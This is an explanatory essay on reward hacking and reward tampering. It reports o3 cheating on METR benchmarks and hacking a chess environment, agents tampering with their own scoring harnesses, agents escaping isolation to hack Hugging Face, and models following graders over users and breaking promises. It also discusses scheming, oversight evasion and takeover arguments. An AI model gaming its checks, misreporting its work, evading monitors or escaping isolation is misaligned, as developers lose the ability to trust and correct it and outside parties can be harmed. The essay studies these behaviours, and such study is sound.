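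METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller collection of research tasks, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated at some point in every run. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The true rates may be considerably higher on both collections. METR searched for cheating by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records, and when it compared the two methods on the same runs, each missed cases that the other found.

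Unlike the boat that went round in circles, o3 could often tell what its designers wanted. After it had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although it could probably tell that the situation was artificial. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

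o3 was no longer in training, so none of these scores was a reward. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat during training, when cheating did bring reward, and then did the same in similar situations. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether o3 was pursuing reward or only repeating a habit.

METR considered the cheating itself fairly harmless because the model openly described what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried that developers might respond by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, which would also encourage the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them.

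Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI models, found similar cheating at chess. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes how the researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they couldn't beat. o3 hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. One of o3's hacks was to edit the file that stored the position of the pieces. This is hard to classify, because the file is both the game and the record that determines who is winning.

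Some AI systems are supposed to rewrite their own software, which gives them many more opportunities to tamper. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records from five agent systems. Four of them repeatedly modify the software that surrounds a language model, including parts that run it, score its work and select which version to keep. An AI auditor found tampering in all five. The share of rounds with at least one case ranged from 18.3 percent in AFlow to 84.6 percent in ADAS.

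Some of these cases were not reward tampering, because Wang and colleagues also count changes that lose records or attribute results to the wrong version. HyperAgents was the system with the most cases, and 59 percent of its cases concerned the software that evaluates results.

The auditor was also unreliable. In a test on edits the researchers had planted, it missed about a quarter of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten such harmless edits and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48 percent. Most real edits are probably easier to judge, because the researchers designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering, but the exact rates are still doubtful.

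More worryingly, in the two systems that ran longest, some of the tampering from the first ten rounds was still present in the final version, 80 to 100 rounds later. Each system kept the versions that seemed to perform best, so a change that inflated a version's score could make that version more likely to be kept.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more serious case. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the hack grew out of joint projects to fool or tamper with the benchmark's automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer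 worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This resembles one part of Cohen's argument, because the agents' interest in how they were scored led them to act against people outside the test. The agents did not gain lasting control of the scorer or anything else, and people could investigate afterwards what had happened.

### How often current models cheat

On at least one set of ordinary tasks, the best models of late 2026 rarely cheat. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of reward hacking on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table gives rates that Gray Swan and InternetUA published for eight of the models.

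| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences this large between models of about the same age suggest that making models more capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often, and that developers' choices probably matter a great deal.

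These rates cover more than tampering with a scorer, because Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent achieves a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the space really was free afterwards.

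A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would need to check more carefully whether developers had really solved the problem. Cawley (2026) raises a different concern in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments give this concern some support, but Gray Swan's rates for ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

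*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string by an approved route. If it finds the real string by a forbidden shortcut, the scorer still works correctly, so this too is gaming rather than tampering.

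Public complaints give a rough idea of how often users notice each kind of behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects reports of misbehaving agents from online forums and uses an AI model to sort them. Of 3,607 reports, the model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and a report can have several labels. Nobody verified the incidents, and the reports can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

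Cheating is difficult to measure even in a laboratory because, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, both people and AI judges can be unreliable at recognising it. This benchmark therefore contains deliberate loopholes whose use a program can detect. This gives a dependable count for those loopholes, but a model may also find others that nobody planted.

### How a review rated the evidence

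Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including reward hacking, that might contribute to a loss of human control. They judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. Three of the reviewers scored every study independently and settled disagreements by majority vote.

The reviewers rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports the concern but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. It rests on only two studies, the Anthropic experiment from 2024 and Palisade's chess experiment. The first found tampering in fewer than 1 percent of trials, after training that might never occur naturally. The reviewers criticised the second for its prompts, the lack of variety among them and an imprecise definition of reward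 hacking. They concluded that neither study shows how readily models would behave this way in realistic use.

These are fair criticisms of the two studies, but the rating was out of date when the review appeared in October 2026. The reviewers had stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and had mostly excluded blog posts, so they did not rate the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used real training tasks, or the hack of Hugging Face, which nobody had set up as an experiment on tampering. Both partly answer the objection that tampering appears only in artificial conditions, though MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model about ways to cheat, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test of their hacking skills.

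Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential studies, which probably favoured the concern because striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones. Even so, no study of any of the eight properties earned their top score for how well its results would apply in the real world. They suspect that researchers may be unable to reach that standard responsibly for the most dangerous properties. A researcher can safely let a model rewrite a copy of its reward code, but can't safely give it a real opportunity to stop people from changing the code back.

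## Whether training produces agents that want reward

When o3 replaced the program that judged its work, it may have been trying to get a high score or repeating a trick that training had reinforced. Cohen's takeover argument assumes a reward-seeking agent, meaning one that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. An agent that only repeats reinforced tricks has no reason to protect its reward from people or from natural threats such as comets.

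### What one update does to the boat

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner disputes the premise that training produces agents that want reward. Turner argues that reward changes a network during training, and that what the network comes to pursue is a separate question.

The boat in CoastRunners can illustrate the point. Suppose it learns by policy gradient, a common method that adjusts the numbers inside a network after each attempt. Let $\theta$ stand for those numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the network chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ for the reward that followed. The simplest update is

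$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely.

At the entrance to the lagoon, the boat can turn in or keep racing. In this simplified example, $\theta$ is a single number and the boat turns in with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50 percent at $\theta = 0$. The boat happens to turn in, completes a loop and earns 60 points. The gradient here is one minus the probability of turning in, or 0.5. With $\eta = 0.01$, the update adds $0.01 \times 60 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to $\theta$. This raises the probability of turning in to 57 percent, and a second loop raises it to 64 percent.

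The 60 points enter the calculation only as a multiplier. The update makes looping more likely, but the network doesn't have to predict the score, represent it or prefer a higher one. The update would work the same way if someone covered the score on the screen.

If someone then ended the training and moved the points to another part of the course, the boat would keep circling in the empty lagoon. A reward-seeking agent would leave once it noticed that the points had gone. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task (eating pizza, in Turner's example) to the task without reward. The boat seems to have this preference on the original course, where it gives up the race for points, but not reliably, because its behaviour depends on the lagoon and not on where the points are.

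By the same reasoning, Turner argues that an agent will seize control of its reward only if something in the agent favours doing so. Training strengthens thoughts about reward if they occur and lead to rewarded actions, but reward doesn't create such thoughts by itself. Turner accepts that some agents might come to value reward strongly, and denies only that reinforcement learning automatically produces such agents. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly and don't have it plan with a model of its actions' effects.

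### The replies by Cohen and Cotra

In the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a reinforcement learning agent as a program that learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then selects the actions that maximise them. Such a program is built to seek reward, so Turner's objection doesn't apply to it. But developers commonly train language models with the kind of update that changed the boat, and for those models Cohen also needs to show that a network that gets high reward is trying to get it.

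Cohen's argument about unfamiliar video games supplies that step because, unlike the boat in the empty lagoon, an agent that does well at each new game can't be relying on habits from old ones. The argument is convincing when points are the only clue to the task. It is weaker for a language model with written instructions, which could do well at many new tasks by working out what the user wants, without thinking about points.

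A remark about dogs in the interview suggests how simple training could still produce planning. Someone who rewards a dog for a trick does not control the program running inside the dog. The dog probably plans ahead, for instance by going into the room where the person with the treats is, and it could plan before anyone trained it. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge, including how people train language models, whereas the boat's network started with none.

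Ajeya Cotra's argument relies on that knowledge. In her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she imagines a company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of computer work, with people's ratings as part of the reward. The raters sometimes mistakenly give higher ratings to something other than what they intend, so a model that works out what they will reward and does that gets more reward than one that always does what they intend.

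Suppose, for illustration, that the raters misjudge 50 of 1,000 tasks. A model that follows their intentions gets full reward on 950 tasks and one that predicts their ratings gets it on all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the company notices a deception and penalises it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn which deceptions people notice. Cotra leaves open whether the model values reward for its own sake or has some other goal and uses its understanding of training to pursue it. Cotra argues that in either case the model would have a reason to take control once people had given it enough power to succeed.

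Both sides accept that training raises reward and that each update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. They disagree about whether that includes reasoning about reward. Turner thinks training ordinarily reinforces a network's many narrower habits and goals before any reasoning about reward occurs. Cotra thinks a model that understands its situation will reason about reward anyway, and that this will earn it more reward because raters make mistakes. Measuring how often a model reasons about what gets rewarded, and how much more reward it earns when it does, would therefore help settle the disagreement.

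### Setting the grader against the user

Observing a model's behaviour is usually not enough to identify a reward-seeker, because doing what the user wants looks the same as doing what the grader rewards whenever the two agree. The grader is the process that scores a model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how far their behaviour shifted to match. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. This is narrower than Turner's definition, which an agent can meet without representing reward.

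*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) includes a simple example. A user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is seeking reward, however. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least 7 percent of transcripts therefore contained such an action without the reasoning. Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt are also unreliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. One model chose the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

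Højmark and colleagues instead gave models false beliefs through fine-tuning, or further training on a limited set of material. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

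A single belief turned out not to be enough. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants lists built with comprehensions, a compact notation in the programming language Python, and that users want ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

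$$R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't}).$$

The measure is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. When averaging over tasks, the researchers compared log-odds instead of shares, because a share already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned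 its new preference the least firmly of the three.

### Later checkpoints sided more with the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, from an o3 run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

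On average, the preference for the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose trivial coding styles, so they also tested honesty. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

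| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The documents didn't make the late checkpoint dishonest, because it had broken the promise at about the same 87 percent rate before it learned from any of them. Its behavior changed more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, although it had also learned that its developer's leaders wanted the job done. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

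Models that had already learned to cheat also followed the grader more closely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the files that tested their work. In gpt-oss-120b, the average preference for the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so neither model could have produced this result just by repeating that behaviour. This is evidence that such training reinforces more than narrow habits.

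### What the experiment leaves open

The rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't show how the released o3 would behave. The fine-tuning might also have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. Differences in how convincing the documents were could distort any single comparison, but they can't easily explain the change between checkpoints that learned from the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the result.

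The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have adopted the beliefs the documents were meant to teach it. The original researchers had warned that they wouldn't know how to interpret a negative result on a new model, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents to work.

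Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic about models' internal activity. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader about 5 percent of the time. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This should not happen if the model had only learned habits that were rewarded. Thinking about the grader therefore seems to have helped Fable 5 get reward, although this doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake.

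### Which traits spread in training

A single training run can't show whether reward-seeking is a general tendency. Some researchers have therefore borrowed mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which traits become more common during training. The basic idea, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it, though its initial likelihood also matters.

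*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation can track this process. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how successfully each individual reproduces, $\bar w$ is its average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to reproduce more. In training, the individuals are a model's attempts at a task. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in 10 percent of attempts, that these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6, and that training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward. The average reward is 0.62, so the share of attempts with such reasoning rises to $0.1 \times 0.8 / 0.62$, or 12.9 percent.

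The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the success. In a small simulation, reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. One trait that tended to occur in good actions became more common, and another that tended to occur in bad ones became rarer, though neither affected the reward. Reasoning about graders could spread the same way if a model tends to think about grading in the attempts where it thinks hardest about the task. So if such reasoning becomes more common during training, that doesn't prove that it increases reward.

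In the same simulation, a trait that no action displayed could neither rise nor fall, which supports Turner's point that reward can't strengthen a thought that never occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) quantifies the effect of rarity for a training method that has a model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts and scores $\bar A$ above that average (its advantage), each batch of training raises the logarithm of its weight by an amount proportional to $\pi \bar A$. A behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of attempts gains a fiftieth as much per batch as one that occurs in half of them with the same advantage. Beam's developers found that they could predict changes in behaviour more accurately from starting frequency and advantage together.

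Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that they verified it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that varied training tasks may help reward-seeking become common even if it is rare at first, and explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model.

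One reason is that a general strategy can be reinforced throughout training, while a narrow habit can be reinforced only in the environments where it is useful. If 10,000 updates are split evenly across 10 environments, a habit useful in only one of them has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If they are split across 1,000 environments, it has 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so that strategy can be reinforced by all 10,000 updates in both cases.

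In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate at the end. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The result doesn't show whether any real training run is varied enough for reward-seeking to dominate.

Variety in training environments also doesn't favour reward-seeking alone, because doing what the user asked is useful in many environments too. If graders always rewarded what developers intended, a model that followed instructions would get as much reward as one that worked out what the grader rewards, and more variety would not favour either. Reward-seeking has an advantage over obedience only where graders reward something developers didn't intend, as in Cotra's argument about mistaken raters. Developers can reduce that advantage by correcting their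 graders, but a model that already predicts its graders well may not reveal the errors they need to correct.

### From pleasing a grader to controlling reward

Writing code in the style that a grader likes is very different from taking control of the grader. In the experiment with o3, the models wrote code that satisfied the grader described in the documents. They had no opportunity to change the grader's preferences, and the results don't show that they would have wanted to. A model can care about a grader's approval without caring about the number that records it, just as Cohen's agent could in principle care about the magic box and not the camera. Rewriting the grader to approve of everything would not give such a model what it wants.

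The difference in time horizon is at least as important. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, which is one attempt at a task. Cohen's agent tries to secure its reward for as long as possible. Ordinary training does little to directly reinforce looking beyond the episode. If an action lowers reward by 0.2 in the current episode and raises it by 0.5 in the next, an update that counts only the current episode makes the action less likely.

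A longer horizon could still develop in several ways. A model that learns to want reward might also want it in later episodes, because training doesn't remove that concern if it loses no reward in the current one. Developers could lengthen the episodes by training models on projects that last for weeks. Or a model might have a long-term goal other than reward and please its graders so that they don't change that goal. Cotra calls this last kind of model a schemer and one that simply wants approval a sycophant. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish them, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. Once the grader loses that power, the schemer has no further reason to behave well.

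Some models already consider effects beyond the current episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of. But a model with other goals would need the same kind of reasoning to protect them.

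Reward-seeking that stays within the episode might be useful to developers. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving such a model the reward it wants as long as it isn't caught acting dangerously, so that it has less to gain from disempowering anyone. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that, if flawed training is going to produce some unwanted motive, developers should steer it towards a harmless desire for reward rather than a long-term desire for power. Both proposals depend on the desire staying easy to satisfy. An agent that wants its reward to be as secure as possible forever can always use more protection, so giving it reward would not remove its reason to take control.

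A more direct test would offer a model a choice between a high score on the current task and lasting influence over how it is graded in future. If checkpoints from later in training chose influence more often, they would be closer to the agent in Cohen's argument. In the experiment with o3, following the grader never required the models to give up any reward.

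## What the accident framing drops and what it keeps

If a model gave up immediate reward to gain lasting influence over its grader and did harm as a result, the harm would still be an accident in the 2016 sense, because the designer would not have intended it. The definition covers harms ranging from a dirty floor to human extinction. But the word "accident" suggests that somebody designs a system badly, the harm stays close to the task, and people notice the fault and fix it. Cohen's argument about tampering differs from this on almost every point.

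### A fault outside the reward

Cohen's magic box has none of the design faults that Amodei and colleagues say cause accidents. The objective is right, and the agent can check it at every step. Amodei and colleagues write that if poor training data causes a system to fail, the system would behave correctly with perfect beliefs. But Cohen's agent starts tampering when its beliefs become more accurate, because it learns something true about its reward from the test with the sheet of paper. In the article The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter say such agents would go wrong even without "evil or foolish" operators.

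The 2016 paper covers this case in its paragraph on environmental embedding, but that paragraph fits poorly in a section about wrong objectives. A designer can respond to a wrong objective by looking for a better one, but that doesn't help if the agent can physically replace any objective.

One could still call this poor design, because somebody chose to build an agent that maximises reward over the long term. The fault would then lie in the kind of agent, and an engineer would never find it by checking the box for errors. Cohen and Hutter suggest that policymakers might ban agents that maximise long-term reward with extensive computation in environments that include people.

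A system can also fail under a correct objective in a more ordinary way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal because it led to good performance in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

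*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The number on the box and the number the camera sees are like the coin and its location, because training rewards an agent equally for pursuing either. Designers can probably fix the coin problem by moving the coin around during training, so poor training data explains that problem well. But Cohen argued that covering the camera during training might not fix reward tampering.

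### Repair by trial and revision

According to the 2016 paper, an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. That doesn't make the agent hard to stop. The boat would have circled for as long as the game ran, but it did nothing to keep researchers from ending the game. Cohen's agent, by contrast, has a reason to interfere with its off-switch.

This difference also affects what people can learn from testing. Suppose a system has ten ways to hack its reward and testers would notice nine of them. If the system stumbles on one at random, the testers have a 90 percent chance of seeing it and starting to look for others. If the system knows which ones they would notice and wants to avoid correction, it uses the tenth and they learn nothing.

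*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing AI from significantly harming humanity. The approach still relies on trial and revision, but the paper states that this works only if general capabilities do not jump suddenly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Without sudden jumps, developers can find flawed assumptions as systems improve.

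The approach doesn't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. Shah and colleagues warn that if AI automates much of AI research, people may have very little time to notice a problem and react. They also say that developers can't wait for such severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. The boat was different because OpenAI could safely learn about the problem by watching it fail.

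### How far the harm can go

Unlike a robot that covers up messes, which eventually has none left to cover, Cohen's agent can always take another precaution to protect its reward, although each one helps less than the last.

Amodei and colleagues did not think the task always limits the harm. They expected accidents to become more serious as systems gained autonomy, because a machine that directly controls an industrial process can cause harm in ways that people may be unable to correct or oversee. Their section on side effects is also close to Russell's argument about unconstrained variables. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

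Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for having influence. A cleaning robot would then avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intended to use the water there. Influence could be measured by empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. But they pointed out that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control things, not how much it can change. A button that an agent can either press or leave alone adds at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of empowerment, whether it rings a bell or cuts the power to a million homes. Penalising empowerment would therefore do little to keep the agent away from the dangerous button.

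### What the system knows

"Accident" also suggests that the system didn't know it was doing anything wrong, which is true of some failures. In the conversation with Baum that Conn recorded, Amodei mentioned Google photo software that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. The network did not know that this was offensive.

Amodei described the machine learning systems of the time as literal-minded and hoped that researchers would someday build systems with more common sense. This suggests that reward hacking comes from a failure to understand what people mean. But when METR asked, o3 recognised that its plan to cheat went against the user's intentions, so common sense prevents cheating only if the system also acts on it.

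Another of Amodei's comparisons fits o3 better. Amodei said that a dishonest cleaner might shove the mess into a closet the employer was unlikely to check. Such a cleaner uses common sense to choose the closet. A system that understands what people want can likewise predict what they will check, though o3 mostly didn't try to hide its cheating.

### People as part of the reward process

In most of the 2016 paper's examples, people are designers who choose a reward and correct it when it fails. People who grade a system's work are also part of the reward process, so the system can increase its reward by changing what they see, believe or are free to do.

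These two roles can conflict. In another experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to their human evaluators but were not right more often. This was gaming if the evaluators misjudged the answers by their usual standards. But the failure misled the same people who were supposed to notice it. The designers of a boat race can look at the boat, but designers who rely on human ratings need some other way to find out when the ratings are wrong.

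In Cohen's argument, the agent has a reason to act against people even if they never grade anything, because they can still take the paper away from the camera.

### What the 2016 paper already contained

Amodei and colleagues had many of the parts of an argument for catastrophe. They described an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, an incentive to coerce or harm the people who give it reward, and an agent capable enough to recognize a trip wire and avoid it. In the section on side effects, they also mention an agent that blocks a person from shutting it down.

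They did not connect these parts. To get from tampering to a loss of control, one has to argue that the agent expects people to undo its tampering, cares about reward far enough ahead for this to matter, expects to do better by stopping them than by behaving well, and can stop them permanently. Cohen and colleagues argued for versions of these steps in 2022. Without these steps, a board-game agent that tampers with its sensor is only a nuisance, because its owner can repair the sensor and start a new game.

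### Why the authors preferred smaller problems

Amodei found that earlier work on how machine learning systems go wrong was scattered across unrelated fields and often specific to one application. There was also work he found thought-provoking by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. The paper was meant for the "middle space" between these two literatures. Amodei expected that studying existing kinds of system first would better equip researchers to think about more extreme scenarios if they came up later.

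Amodei and colleagues gave a similar reason for working differently from MIRI, which had studied wireheading more philosophically. They expected experiments on practical problems to help against many risks, both short-term and long-term. Learning how to keep a robot from fooling its sensors, for example, is useful even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Olah said the five problems were minor at the time but important for future systems.

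Later research supports this defence. John Schulman, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped to measure how language models overoptimise their proxies, and Anthropic's researchers counted how often a model rewrote its reward code. These experiments made some of the paper's thought experiments measurable. But the method works best for the parts of the argument that researchers can test safely, and nobody can responsibly give a powerful agent a real chance to disempower people to see whether it would.

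Two of the paper's authors have since written about catastrophe directly. Christiano published an account of gradual loss of control in 2019. Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, says in the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it.

Amodei, however, only partly accepts the older arguments. *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes a passage saying that one of the simple theory's most important hidden assumptions has not matched practice. According to the excerpts in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing, and later training is thought to select among these more than it focuses the model on a new goal. If that is right, ordinary training is less likely to produce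 the kind of agent Cohen's argument requires, one that cares only about reward.

The same excerpts describe a remedy like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. Anthropic now asks models in training to reward hack whenever they can, because this helps the company understand its training environments and lets a model go on seeing itself as a "good person". In the 2016 paper, the harm came from what the robot did with a loophole, but developers now also worry about what a model might learn about itself by using one.

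### What arguments for catastrophe leave out

Arguments for catastrophe also have gaps, and they rarely include frequencies. Cohen estimated the chance of catastrophe by combining judgements about the assumptions, not by counting agents that tampered. Gray Swan's figures for cheating are weak evidence about takeover, but developers can use them to compare products, and researchers can use them to check whether a remedy works.

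*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a researcher who considers the arguments about misalignment more uncertain because they extrapolate further. That is a fair criticism of the tampering argument, which starts from an agent holding a sheet of paper and ends with the use of all the energy on Earth. The conclusion could still be true, but each step away from observed systems adds another chance of error.

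These arguments also leave out ordinary harm. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes machine learning systems as powerful but fragile, and lists cars, planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons as places where an unpredictable failure could do serious harm. Such a failure doesn't require the system to want anything. A hospital that guarded only against agents seeking control of their reward would still be unprepared for software that misreads a scan.

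Testing is harder to fit into an argument about agents that behave well until they can win. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safe system passes a test 99 percent of the time, a clumsy reward hacker 50 percent, and an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity 98 percent. After ten independent passes, the odds that the system is safe and not a clumsy reward hacker have risen by a factor of

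$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 926.$$

The odds that it is safe and not a patient agent have risen by a factor of only

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{10} \approx 1.11.$$

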